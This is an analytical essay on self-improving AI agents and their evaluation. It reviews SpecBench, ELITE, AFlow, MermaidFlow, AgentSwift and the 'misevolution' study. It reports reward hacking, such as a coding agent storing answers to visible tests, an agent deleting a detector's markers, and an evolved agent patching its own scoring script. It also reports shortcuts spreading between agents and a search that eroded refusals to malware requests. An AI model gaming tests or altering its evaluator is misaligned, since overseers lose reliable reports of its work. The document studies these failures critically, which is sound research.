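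Even an evaluator that works as intended can reward the wrong thing. The paper-review agents learned to predict past conference decisions, so if the reviewers were biased, a more accurate agent reproduces their bias more faithfully. *Hyperagents* raises this problem and recommends designing benchmarks and selecting data carefully, and reviewing the evaluation criteria periodically.

The protected part therefore has to be fixed for the agent but open to revision by people. An early case was EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules. They count this as a limitation, since the program could not judge its own progress. But it also meant that the program could not alter its judge, and that the user could notice when a rule was succeeding for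 a bad reason. *Hyperagents* warns that systems like the ones it describes may eventually change faster than people can audit them.

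## SpecBench: passing the visible tests without meeting the specification

Even tests that an agent cannot alter may cover only part of what people want. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures this problem in coding agents that write whole systems from scratch. The agent can run one set of tests while it works, but a second set stays hidden until the end.

### One specification, two sets of tests

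Each of the 30 tasks (the paper's full list has 31) asks for a complete piece of software. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and the visible tests. It then writes code, runs those tests and revises the code for a fixed number of steps.

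A visible test checks one feature. A hidden test combines several, as real use would. In the SQL database task, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A hidden test might run a query like this one, which needs all three:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
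HAVING COUNT(*) > 5
```

The specification warns the agent that the software will face such combinations. According to Zhao and colleagues, the hidden tests therefore add no new requirements, and every task comes with a reference program that passes both sets. Their measure of reward hacking is the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

On the SQL task, agents often wrote a separate routine for each feature. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping routine could not find columns that came from a join. Its gap was 65 points. (The task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one moves the gap by nine points.)

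The most extreme case came from the C compiler task, which had 46 visible and 299 hidden tests. OpenAI's Codex agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, it wrote a shorter program that recognised the visible test cases and returned answers the agent had stored, without compiling anything.

| Program from the compiler run | Visible | Hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
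| Stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |

The search loop ranked programs by visible score, so it chose the stored answers.

### Length, iterations and model strength

In about 2,000 runs, the study tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. Each agent worked inside one of three loops. AIDE grows a tree of programs and usually extends the one with the highest visible score. Linear revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program, but keeps the version with the highest visible score.

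Longer tasks had larger gaps, at least among the worst runs. The 90th percentile of the gap (the level exceeded by one run in ten) rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. This is consistent with *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which found that attempts to obtain an answer without working it out were concentrated on the hardest problems.

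But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and other things change with it. The visible test suites don't grow with the task, so the short tasks have about one visible test per 100 lines of the reference program and the long ones have one per 840. The programming languages also differ, with most of the short tasks in Python and all the long ones in C or Go.

More iterations did not close the gap. With AIDE and Linear, the typical gap grew late in the search, while with Autoresearch it stayed fairly flat but above zero. The numbers are clearer in an earlier study by the same group, printed as an appendix, in which agents optimized pieces of GPU code. They could see how fast each piece ran alone, but not how fast a full training job ran with it. The share of tasks in which agents sped up the piece but not the full job rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

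That study also had the models check their own search for signs of cheating. When they did so after each visible improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the GPU tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Weaker models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that is a rough guide to programming ability. Nearly all the models scored high on the visible tests, so only their hidden-test scores distinguished them. Stronger models still had gaps, and Claude Code's were roughly 43 to 48 points under all three loops.

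Newer models cheat less on some measures, but the rates depend heavily on the benchmark. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) reports that on CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11% and Grok the highest at 78%. Both benchmarks count acts of cheating, so neither rate can be converted into a SpecBench gap.

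### What the gap cannot separate

Zhao and colleagues treat a positive gap as reward hacking and a gap of zero as its absence, but their compiler results support neither interpretation. Some compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests.

However, Claude's C Compiler, which nobody had optimised against SpecBench, had a gap of 14.5 points. Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite. It failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests, mostly by accepting invalid programs. The hidden tests include 61 that check whether the compiler rejects such programs, and these do not combine features from the visible tests.

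Ordinary bugs can open a gap too. Suppose each feature of a program works in a share p of cases, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes with probability p, and a test that combines k features passes with probability pᵏ, so the expected gap is

Δ = p − pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the gap is 17 points even if the program takes no shortcuts. But most programs in the study passed nearly all their visible tests, and with p = 0.98 the gap would be only four points. Independent bugs therefore can't account for gaps above 40 points. The programs must handle combinations much worse than their visible scores suggest, though we can't tell why from this calculation.

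Zhao and colleagues read and classified some of the programs. Deliberate exploits such as the stored answers were rare. Most failures were features that worked only in isolation, or edge cases that the agent had missed. The researchers describe the isolated features as a natural result of working through one test at a time, not as cheating. A programmer who ran out of time might leave code in a similar state, and the agent had only 10 minutes for each step (20 for compilers), however large the task.

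Extra visible tests help distinguish a lack of feedback from a lack of ability. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the SQL gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could already do the work but had received no feedback on it. The compiler gap grew by 25 points and several others hardly moved, probably because the combinations were too hard for the agent.

Hidden tests can also be unfair. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined another coding benchmark and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on a name or path the agent could not have inferred. SpecBench's reference programs show that a program can pass every test, but they don't show that the specification alone contains enough information to write such a program.

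Some methods detect cheating directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a model judged the agents' work and caught clear cases of cheating so well that hidden tests added little. However, the benchmark uses small programming problems, where there are fewer opportunities for features to fail to work together.

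### Shortcuts in an archive of agents

SpecBench tests the programs that agents write and does not evolve the agents, so it is only an inference that an archive ranked by visible tests would pass shortcuts on to later agents. The compiler run is the closest evidence for it. If its two programs were entries in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, with no children yet, the program that stores answers would have a weight of 0.99 for selection as a parent under the visible scores, and the real compiler would have 0.57. Under the hidden scores, their weights would be 0.007 and 0.33.

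The effect would probably be weaker among agents, because an agent's score covers many tasks. An agent's descendants would inherit whatever made the shortcut likely, such as a prompt that tells the model to get the visible tests to pass by any means.

There is direct evidence that shortcuts spread when one coding agent reuses another's solutions. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave agents passing programs by other agents as examples, some of which had only fooled the tests. Suppose an agent sees k examples, adopts a shortcut with probability θ if exactly one of them contains it, and passes with probability u if none does. A small share of shortcuts then grows from one agent to the next if

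kθ / u > 1

With five examples and θ = 0.1, the value is 0.63 for an agent that solves 80% of its tasks and 1.25 for one that solves 40%. Shortcuts should therefore take hold mainly on hard tasks, and in the experiments they did. A second model that reviewed the code blocked most shortcuts but also rejected some genuine solutions. The original shortcuts came from models whose training had rewarded them for exploiting the tests, so shortcuts may have been more common than in an ordinary archive.

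Ranking by hidden results might prevent the problem. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent's code evolve for eight days and kept a new version only if its work scored better on data the agent could not see. On GPU tasks not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% midway and 32% at the end.

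This is a fall from 21 to 12 cases out of 38, in a single lineage. There was no parallel run that selected on visible scores, so it is unclear whether selecting on hidden scores caused the fall. The final agent's code also included a patch for one task's hidden scoring script, which had been crashing whenever a single test case failed. The patch was helpful, but it shows that an evolved agent could affect its own scoring.

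### ELITE: evolving an agent without task scores

Running every candidate on tasks costs money, and the search may adapt to those tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolved agents with simpler methods on equal budgets and tested them on new tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the gain on tasks outside the search was only 0.6 points, although evolution helped in long games.

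Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the loop altogether. Their method, ELITE, goes through up to ten generations. In each one:

1. A model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness in the code.
2. The agent implements each proposal separately, in its own copy of the same parent.
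3. Static checks and trial imports exclude copies that are empty, don't load or change forbidden files.
4. The agent reads a summary of every remaining copy and the full code of the few most promising ones. It decides which mechanisms fit together and writes them afresh into the parent.
5. The result replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including short trial runs of its main routine in set scenarios. Otherwise the parent stays.

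In one generation, one copy could report failed commands but hung on large outputs, while another could read large outputs but did not report failures. The combined agent returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, running each method three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Darwin and Huxley used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches.

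| | Start | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 60.0 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 64.0 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 73.3 |
| Polyglot (%) | 64.0 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Task runs during evolution | | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Estimated cost | | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The Pro scores are biased in favor of Darwin and Huxley, because their searches used the same 60 tasks. On the other two benchmarks, their agents did about as well as the starting agent, while ELITE's did clearly better. In the original Darwin experiments, however, gains carried over to Polyglot. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again came last on Pro and first on the other two, though Darwin and Huxley had only one run each. The hours differ partly because some systems ran more in parallel than others.

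In another experiment, Ren and colleagues kept the seven copies but chose the one that scored best on 30 Pro tasks. The final agent scored 91.7% on Pro, 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. This resembles the SpecBench pattern, since the agent scored higher on the tests that guided the choice than on the others. But this was a single run, and the Polyglot shortfall is about four tasks out of 50.

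SWE-bench Pro is also an unreliable measure. OpenAI judged roughly 30% of its tasks to be flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026). The coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. An evolved agent with better search tools might also get better at finding such fixes, and the resulting rise in its score would look like progress.

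### Errors that ELITE avoids and errors it misses

An ELITE agent gains nothing during evolution by storing answers, or by deleting a detector's markers as one Darwin machine agent did. Lucky test results also can't determine which agent survives. Fewer programs run on tasks without anyone having read them, but each accepted agent writes the next generation's code, so the loop still needs a sandbox. Ren and colleagues ran their loop in containers.

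As a tradeoff, the loop cannot detect when an agent gets worse. After one run, Ren and colleagues tested its agents. In the first generation that produced an accepted agent, six of the seven copies solved between 46 and 50 of the 60 Pro tasks, and the seventh solved two.

No check had identified the fault. Over the whole run, the checks on copies produced seven rejections, of which six were false alarms and one was for editing a forbidden file. The combined agent scored 81.7%, so the fault did not spoil it, through either good judgement or luck. But two of the run's five accepted updates lowered the score, and the loop kept both.

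The checks still matter, because without them the final agents did worse than the starting agent on Verified and Polyglot and no better on Pro.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) points out that an average can also hide losses, because newly solved tasks offset tasks that the agent can no longer solve. ELITE's final DeepSeek agent improved on eight of the 11 software projects in the Pro set and got worse on one. The loop could not detect that loss, nor would it detect an agent that had become careless with files outside its task.

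Judging changes by reading them also has weaknesses. One model proposes the changes, writes them and decides which to keep, so a mistaken belief about what helps can survive all three steps. The model may also give too much weight to convincing explanations. When Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues passed programs along a chain of agents, the comments defending one shortcut became more persuasive. Nobody has tested whether ELITE would reject such code.

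An operator could catch many of the performance losses by testing only the accepted agents and rolling back any that do worse. For the run with five accepted updates, testing each agent on 60 tasks would take 300 task runs, compared with about 800 for Darwin or Huxley. ELITE keeps a single lineage and no archive, so the operator would have to store the earlier versions. The operator would also need fresh tasks for a final score.

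## AFlow and MermaidFlow: limiting agents to approved building blocks

ELITE lets a model write almost any code that loads. AFlow and MermaidFlow instead supply ready-made steps written by people, and the model mainly arranges them. This makes the search easier, and in MermaidFlow also lets a program check part of an agent before the agent runs. Both systems still allow some unrestricted code.

### How AFlow searches

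Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, treat an agent as a workflow, which is a set of model calls joined by Python code. They fix the model, the output format and the temperature, a setting for how random the model's replies are. The meta agent writes the prompts and the joining code. It can also use seven operators, which are ready-made steps:

- Generate writes an answer or a program.
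- Format puts an answer into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises an answer and corrects it.
- Ensemble chooses among several answers.
- Test runs a program on test cases and tries to repair it if it fails.
- Programmer writes Python code and runs it.
- Custom makes a plain model call with any prompt.

AFlow explores arrangements of these steps with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and its children are edited versions of it. The search starts from a blank template. AFlow runs this template five times on the validation questions and keeps the questions whose scores vary most. The search then repeats four steps.

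1. **Selection.** AFlow draws a parent from the three best workflows and the starting template.
2. **Expansion.** The meta agent receives the parent, a record of earlier edits to it and their results, and logs of wrong answers beside the expected ones. It makes one change.
3. **Evaluation.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores.
4. **Feedback.** AFlow adds the change and its result to the parent's record, which the meta agent will read if that parent comes up again.

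The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three stay the same for five rounds. In the selection step, workflow i has the probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is a workflow's score and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favours high scores. The main text sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4, while the appendix swaps the two values.

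In one run on maths problems, three workflows scored 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%, and the template scored 48.7%. If the score s is in percentage points, the main text's values give these four a 43%, 27%, 22% and 8% chance of being chosen. If s is a fraction, as in the printed log, each has about a 25% chance, so the scores hardly affect the choice.

The log of that run also shows how broken code can mislead the search. Three of the 17 edits in rounds 2 to 18 scored exactly zero, probably because the programs failed to run. One of these was in round 12, when the meta agent proposed generating several solutions by different approaches and choosing the best. In round 16, it proposed the same change to the same parent in the same words, and the workflow scored 52.1%, compared with the parent's 53.8%. The idea could therefore work, but AFlow's record lists both attempts as failures and doesn't distinguish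 a bad idea from a bug.

### Unrestricted code inside an approved step

AFlow's representation is less restricted than Yue and colleagues' classification of it as a typed operator graph suggests. The code that joins the operators is ordinary Python, and the meta agent's prompt encourages loops and conditions. The Programmer operator also runs whatever program the model writes.

In the code that Zhang, Xiang and colleagues published, this operator runs the model's program with Python's `exec` function, in a thread of the same process, with a time limit of 180 seconds. That code doesn't restrict imports, file access or network access. Python has no way to force a running thread to stop, so the time limit can't end a program that is stuck in a loop. AFlow therefore needs a sandbox as much as Meta Agent Search does.

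### MermaidFlow's graphs

*MermaidFlow* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to catch faulty workflows before they run. Its meta agent writes each workflow in Mermaid, a text notation for flowcharts. Every node has a type that determines its inputs and outputs. There are six types, most of them close to AFlow's operators, and the prompt forbids the meta agent to invent others.

The formal design also limits how a workflow may change. For example, an edit may insert a node v between nodes a and b only if

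T_out(a) = T_in(v) and T_out(v) = T_in(b)

where T_in and T_out are the types of a node's input and output. Other rules cover rewording a node's instructions, deleting a node, redirecting an arrow, replacing a section, and swapping sections between two workflows. Zheng and colleagues state that each permitted edit turns a valid graph into another valid graph. By induction, a search that starts from a valid graph and makes only permitted edits never leaves the valid set.

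In practice, the meta agent writes out a whole new graph and sometimes breaks the rules, so the system also needs a checker. A longer version of the paper, *MermaidFlow* (2025), lists five checks:

- The graph has an entry node and an exit node.
- Every node lies on a path from the entry to the exit.
- The entry and exit nodes have the right type.
- Every other node has a type from the approved list.
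- Every ensemble node has at least two incoming arrows.

Mermaid's compiler then checks the syntax. If a graph fails, the meta agent receives the errors and tries again. The meta agent proposes four graphs in each round, and a model acting as judge picks one. GPT-4o-mini translates that graph into Python, and the system runs the code on the validation questions.

The checker's guarantee has two gaps. First, the algorithm as printed returns the last graph even if every attempt has failed the checks. Second, the guarantee doesn't extend to the Python, because a language model translates the graph into code. Zheng and colleagues report that MermaidFlow produced valid Python in more than 90% of attempts, but not all. An ordinary program that turned each node into a fixed piece of code would remove most of the uncertainty in translation.

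### A valid workflow can still give bad advice

Suppose a workflow answers questions about medicines. In Mermaid, without the lines that assign types and colours, it might look like this:

```text
flowchart TD
PROBLEM([Problem])
A["Custom (role: solver_1)"]
B["Custom (role: solver_2)"]
V["ScEnsemble"]
RETURN([Return response & cost])
PROBLEM --> |input| A
PROBLEM --> |input| B
A --> V
B --> V
V --> RETURN
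```

Two solvers answer the question separately, and the ensemble node V chooses between their answers. The solvers' instructions, stored in a separate file, are to work out the dose and warn about dangerous combinations.

The meta agent now deletes solver B to save a model call. This leaves V with one incoming arrow, so the checker rejects the graph before anything runs.

Next, the meta agent restores solver B and changes both solvers' instructions to "Give a single number and no warnings." The nodes and arrows stay the same, and rewording is a permitted edit, so the graph passes every check. A user who asks how many paracetamol tablets to take after heavy drinking may now get a number with no warning. If the evaluator only compares numbers with an answer key, the edit doesn't lower the score and may raise it by making the answers easier to read automatically.

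The checker establishes that a workflow is well formed, which depends only on the text of the graph. Rice's theorem is no obstacle to that. Whether the workflow behaves well depends on what the model replies to particular questions, and the graph contains almost no information about that. MermaidFlow's subtitle describes its search as "safety-constrained", but the constraints are there to make workflows run. Zheng and colleagues tested it only on maths and programming. (Later experiments found that AFlow's search can weaken an agent's refusals, a change that no check of this kind would detect.)

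Even the check on form is looser than the formal rules. Suppose the meta agent deletes solver B and draws an arrow from PROBLEM to V. The ensemble again has two inputs, but one of them is the question. A type comparison should reject this, but none of the five listed checks compares the types at the two ends of an arrow.

MermaidFlow's best workflow for grade-school maths contains a similar mistake. MermaidFlow's guide requires that the problem given to a Programmer node come from the entry node. In the printed workflow, the last Programmer node receives the ensemble's chosen solution as its problem, not the original question. This node is meant to refine and format the answer, so the mistake may do little harm, and the workflow still scored 92.4%.

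Different rules would make the method more useful for control, and *MermaidFlow* notes that people can easily add their own to the checker. A hospital could ban Programmer nodes, or require every path to the exit to pass through a step that restores missing warnings. In a graph without loops, the checker could also calculate the maximum number of model calls. The model inside the warning step could still fail, but the check would guarantee that the workflow includes the step, provided the translation follows the graph.

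### The comparisons with Meta Agent Search

Both papers compare their system with Meta Agent Search, using GPT-4o-mini to answer the test questions. The four tests they share are grade-school maths (GSM8K), hard competition maths (MATH), and two sets of short programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

| % correct | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AFlow's paper** | | | | |
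| One direct question | 92.7 | 48.6 | 87.0 | 71.8 |
| Meta Agent Search | 90.8 | 35.4 | 82.4 | 53.4 |
| AFlow | 93.5 | 56.2 | 94.7 | 83.4 |
| **MermaidFlow's paper** | | | | |
| One direct question | 87.6 | 46.3 | 87.5 | 70.3 |
| Meta Agent Search | 88.4 | 43.2 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| AFlow | 90.1 | 52.8 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| MermaidFlow | 92.4 | 55.4 | 92.9 | 82.3 |

AFlow and MermaidFlow each ran for 20 rounds, and Meta Agent Search ran for 30. AFlow's paper used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta agent for both AFlow and Meta Agent Search. AFlow averaged 80.3% across tests that included two on reading. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2%, lower than the 72.8% from asking GPT-4o-mini directly. In MermaidFlow's paper, the meta agent was GPT-4o-mini, and MermaidFlow averaged 80.75%, AFlow 78.67% and Meta Agent Search 73.69%.

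The results for Meta Agent Search are hard to reconcile. On MBPP, it scored 24 points higher with the weaker meta agent. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested it with GPT-4o-mini, on competition problems chosen in the same way, and measured 54.3%, compared with 56.2% for AFlow. The published scores for Meta Agent Search on these problems range from 35.4% to 54.3%, while AFlow's range only from 52.8% to 56.2%. AFlow looks more reliable, but its lead in any single paper is weak evidence of how much better it is.

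These comparisons also don't show that a narrower search space caused the gains. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues themselves attribute Meta Agent Search's weakness to how its search algorithm uses the archive, and El and colleagues' results support this explanation. Besides the operators, AFlow adds error logs and repeated evaluation.

One experiment did change only the operators. Without them, AFlow scored 93.1% on GSM8K instead of 93.5%, and it still found a way to generate several answers and select one. The small drop is only weak evidence that the operators matter little, because asking the model directly already scores 92.7% on this test, which left little room for any design to improve.

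Operators can also give agents extra information. On MBPP, where AFlow had its largest lead, its Test operator runs each program on the problem's first test case. If the agents from Meta Agent Search had no such access, part of the 30-point difference comes from that feedback.

Zheng and colleagues say their system, MermaidFlow, differs from AFlow mainly in its search space. Their best evidence is that only about 50% of AFlow's programs worked. Over 20 rounds, that leaves about ten workflows to learn from, compared with at least 18 for MermaidFlow. However, MermaidFlow also considers four candidates per round, has a judge choose among them, returns errors to the meta agent, and sometimes combines two parents. Isolating the effect of the notation would require running the same search once with Mermaid and once with Python, which neither paper does.

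The advantage in producing working programs may also shrink as meta agents improve. The 50% figure comes from GPT-4o-mini editing Python. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only three of the 17 edits in AFlow's printed log scored zero, and current models make far fewer coding errors than either of those models.

### Cheaper search, fewer designs

Yue and colleagues argue that search becomes too expensive when most candidates are invalid, and that the choice of operators often matters as much as the search algorithm. Good operators build in what people already know, so the search doesn't have to rediscover it. In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), one AFlow search with the recommended settings cost about $44, far less than Hu and colleagues' searches, though those used other models and tasks.

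Restricting the building blocks also lets people check a reusable workflow before they deploy it, and in some fields they can check more than whether it is well formed. VFlow, described by Yue and colleagues, designs workflows for writing hardware code. Its search uses tools that test whether the code works and whether it can be turned into a physical circuit, though few tasks have verifiers that strong.

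The search can't find designs that its notation can't express. MermaidFlow's formal design excludes loops, and its maths guide provides no branches. The simple arithmetic agent has no direct equivalent because its fourth call is optional, and the closest graph always makes that call. The best puzzle agent from Meta Agent Search would need a new operator for its repeated revisions.

People could keep adding operators, but they would have to know what was missing. *A²Flow* (2025) automates this step. According to Yue and colleagues, it extracts operators from demonstrations, groups them into reusable patterns and refines them before the search. This partly answers the objection, but people no longer write the building blocks, so someone would have to review the extracted ones before calling them approved.

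### AgentSwift's replaceable parts

AgentSwift takes a middle position, keeping the interfaces between an agent's parts largely the same but leaving the code inside each part unrestricted. Each agent consists of a workflow and up to three plug-in parts, for memory, tool use and planning. The search can swap in a part from a library, have a model write new code for a part, or adjust a part in response to failures.

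Li and colleagues compared AgentSwift with other systems on seven tests that include household tasks in a text world, online shopping and travel planning. Each system could evaluate 60 agents. AgentSwift averaged 61.8%, AFlow 52.6% and Meta Agent Search 49.6%. AgentSquare, an earlier system that combines similar parts within a fixed workflow, averaged 56.3%. It scored higher than AFlow on six of the seven tests despite its less flexible workflow, which suggests that suitable parts matter more for such tasks than a flexible arrangement.

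Both the library and the freedom to write new code contributed to the result.

| AgentSwift (% solved) | Household tasks | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.6 | 62.8 |
| No swapping of existing parts | 73.9 | 58.8 |
| No newly written parts | 76.1 | 56.2 |
| No adjustment after failures | 77.6 | 62.1 |

Existing parts mattered most for household tasks, and new code mattered most in maths, where the system without new code did no better than AFlow.

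AgentSwift also saves money by predicting scores. Li and colleagues scored 220 agents and used most of them to train a small language model to estimate how well a design would do, so that the search fully tests only the most promising candidates. The budget of 60 doesn't appear to include these 220. On designs kept out of training, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.90. On a new type of task, with 30 examples to adapt to it, the correlation fell to 0.45, which is low enough that the search could discard many good designs.

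AgentSwift adds each new part it writes to a shared pool that later agents can use, so a fault in one memory module could reach many agents. Because agents are divided into parts, a reviewer could prevent this by inspecting each module once, before it enters the pool. The reviewer would need to check more than the module's interface. The memory module that AgentSwift wrote for household tasks looks for the third occurrence of "Your task is to:" in its input, presumably because two worked examples come before the real task. This module would fit another agent's interface but crash if that agent's input had only one example.

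## The misevolution experiments: optimising for accuracy weakens refusals

AFlow's own tests measure how many maths, programming and reading problems its workflows solve, but not whether the workflows still refuse requests they should refuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusals before and after an AFlow search and found that most had disappeared.

They call it misevolution when an agent changes itself to improve and the change has a harmful side effect that nobody intended. This can happen without an attacker, training on harmful examples, or reward hacking. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 hacked its reward by fooling its detector, but an agent can misevolve while solving every problem honestly, because it can lose something the evaluator never measured.

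An agent can evolve in its model weights, its memory, its workflow or its tools, and Shao and colleagues tested all four. Every model they tested became less safe after self-training, and a coding agent that stored lessons from earlier tasks went from refusing 99.4% of harmful requests to 54.4%. The other two parts, workflows and tools, are program code.

### Better at coding, worse at refusing

The workflow experiment used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The starting agent made a single call to the model and returned the answer. AFlow then ran 20 rounds of search on problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

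Shao and colleagues took the workflow that did best on HumanEval's test problems and compared it with the starting agent on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code from eight malware families. They later added a sentence about safety to one step of the workflow and ran the test again. They report percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Response to 160 harmful requests | Starting agent | After the search | After the search, with a safety sentence |
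|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 58 (36.3%) | 9 (5.6%) | 21 (13.1%) |
| Harmful request succeeded | 87 (54.4%) | 133 (83.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |
| Neither | 15 (9.4%) | 18 (11.3%) | 15 (9.4%) |

The search did not select for agents that kept refusing harmful requests. HumanEval contains only harmless exercises, so an agent's willingness to write malware does not affect its score.

The winning workflow does not look dangerous. It asks the model for three independent solutions and an ensemble step picks one, much like the arithmetic agent at the start of this subject, which makes three tries. The ensemble is on AFlow's list of ready-made steps, so restricting the search to approved building blocks would not have prevented the drop in refusals. A reviewer reading the workflow line by line would probably have approved it too.

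### What the ensemble explains

Shao and colleagues blame the ensemble step, which they say can amplify harm by preferring the more detailed answer. Their example is a request for a program that makes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, send spam. Two of the three solutions print a message claiming to have contacted the attacker's server and then send the spam. The third opens a real connection and waits for commands. The ensemble, which is supposed to choose the most consistent solution, chose the third on the grounds that it followed the description most closely, which would be a good reason in an ordinary programming task.

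But all three solutions comply with the request. The example shows how an ensemble can make a harmful answer worse, and the main result is that refusals disappeared. In the table, refusals fall by 49 and successes rise by 46, while the group in between hardly changes. If the ensemble had mainly been replacing feeble malware with working malware, that middle group should have shrunk. (These are net figures, so they could hide some movement in both directions.)

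An ensemble could also remove refusals directly. Suppose each of the three trials refuses with probability r, independently of the others, and the ensemble picks a program whenever it has one to pick. The workflow then refuses only if all three trials refuse:

r³ = 0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the 5.6% in the experiment, but it may be a coincidence. The test ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's replies to the same prompt very similar. If the three trials always agreed, the ensemble would leave the refusal rate at 36.3%.

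The safety sentence told the ensemble to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. If each trial still refused as often as the starting agent, the ensemble would have had a refusal available for at least 36.3% of the requests (74% if the trials were independent). An ensemble that followed its new instruction would have chosen the refusal. But the workflow refused only 13.1% of the requests, so either the trials had become less likely to refuse, or the ensemble kept discarding refusals despite the instruction. Less frequent refusals in the trials would point to something else that the search changed, such as the wording of the prompts. The replies from the individual trials would show which happened.

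### One run, and the missing control

The fall from 58 refusals to nine is far too large to be chance variation in the replies. The experiment therefore shows that a search on harmless problems, using ordinary components, can produce an agent that is better at its task but refuses much less often. We can't tell how often searches have this result from one search, with one model, on one set of problems. A second search might have found a workflow with no ensemble.

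How much refusals weaken also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-72B complied with more than half of the requests before the search began. Under the same assumptions as above, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would still refuse 97% of them inside a three-way ensemble, so the refusal rate of a model with firm refusals might fall very little.

To separate the ensemble's effect from the search's, someone would need to build the ensemble by hand, with the starting agent's prompt and no optimisation, and run it on the same 160 requests. If it also refused about 6%, the ensemble alone could explain the loss, and an engineer could easily cause the same loss without using AFlow. If it refused about 36%, the cause would be something else the search changed. Testing a single call with the evolved prompt would show how much the prompt contributes.

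There is some reason to suspect that the prompt affected the refusal rate. In a separate memory experiment with the same model and requests, Shao and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 46.3% before any evolution, which is ten points, or 16 requests, higher than the starting agent's rate here. Some difference between the two setups apparently caused this gap without any evolution.

Later work supports this suspicion. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) sends the same harmful scenario to a model directly, through a planner, and through a pipeline that presents the work as already approved. Recasting the request as plausible operational work was enough to make GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models comply more often. The paper recommends reporting such comparisons before blaming a failure on "multi-agent architecture". *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven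 Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly examines whether memory's effect on safety comes from the content of stored experience or from the longer prompt that comes with it.

### Measuring safety along the way

Gong, Bi and colleagues' September 2026 survey, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, offers terms and measurements for this kind of problem, but no new experiments. They define evolutionary safety as the study of how safety properties survive, weaken or recover while a system builds on its own improvements. A failure in a single conversation counts only if it persists into later versions, influences later updates, or spreads to something derived from the system.

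They describe six forms that the risk can take:

- The agent's priorities drift away from its intended goals.
- Later updates build on earlier errors.
- False or hostile information enters the agent's stored experience.
- A safety constraint erodes while performance improves.
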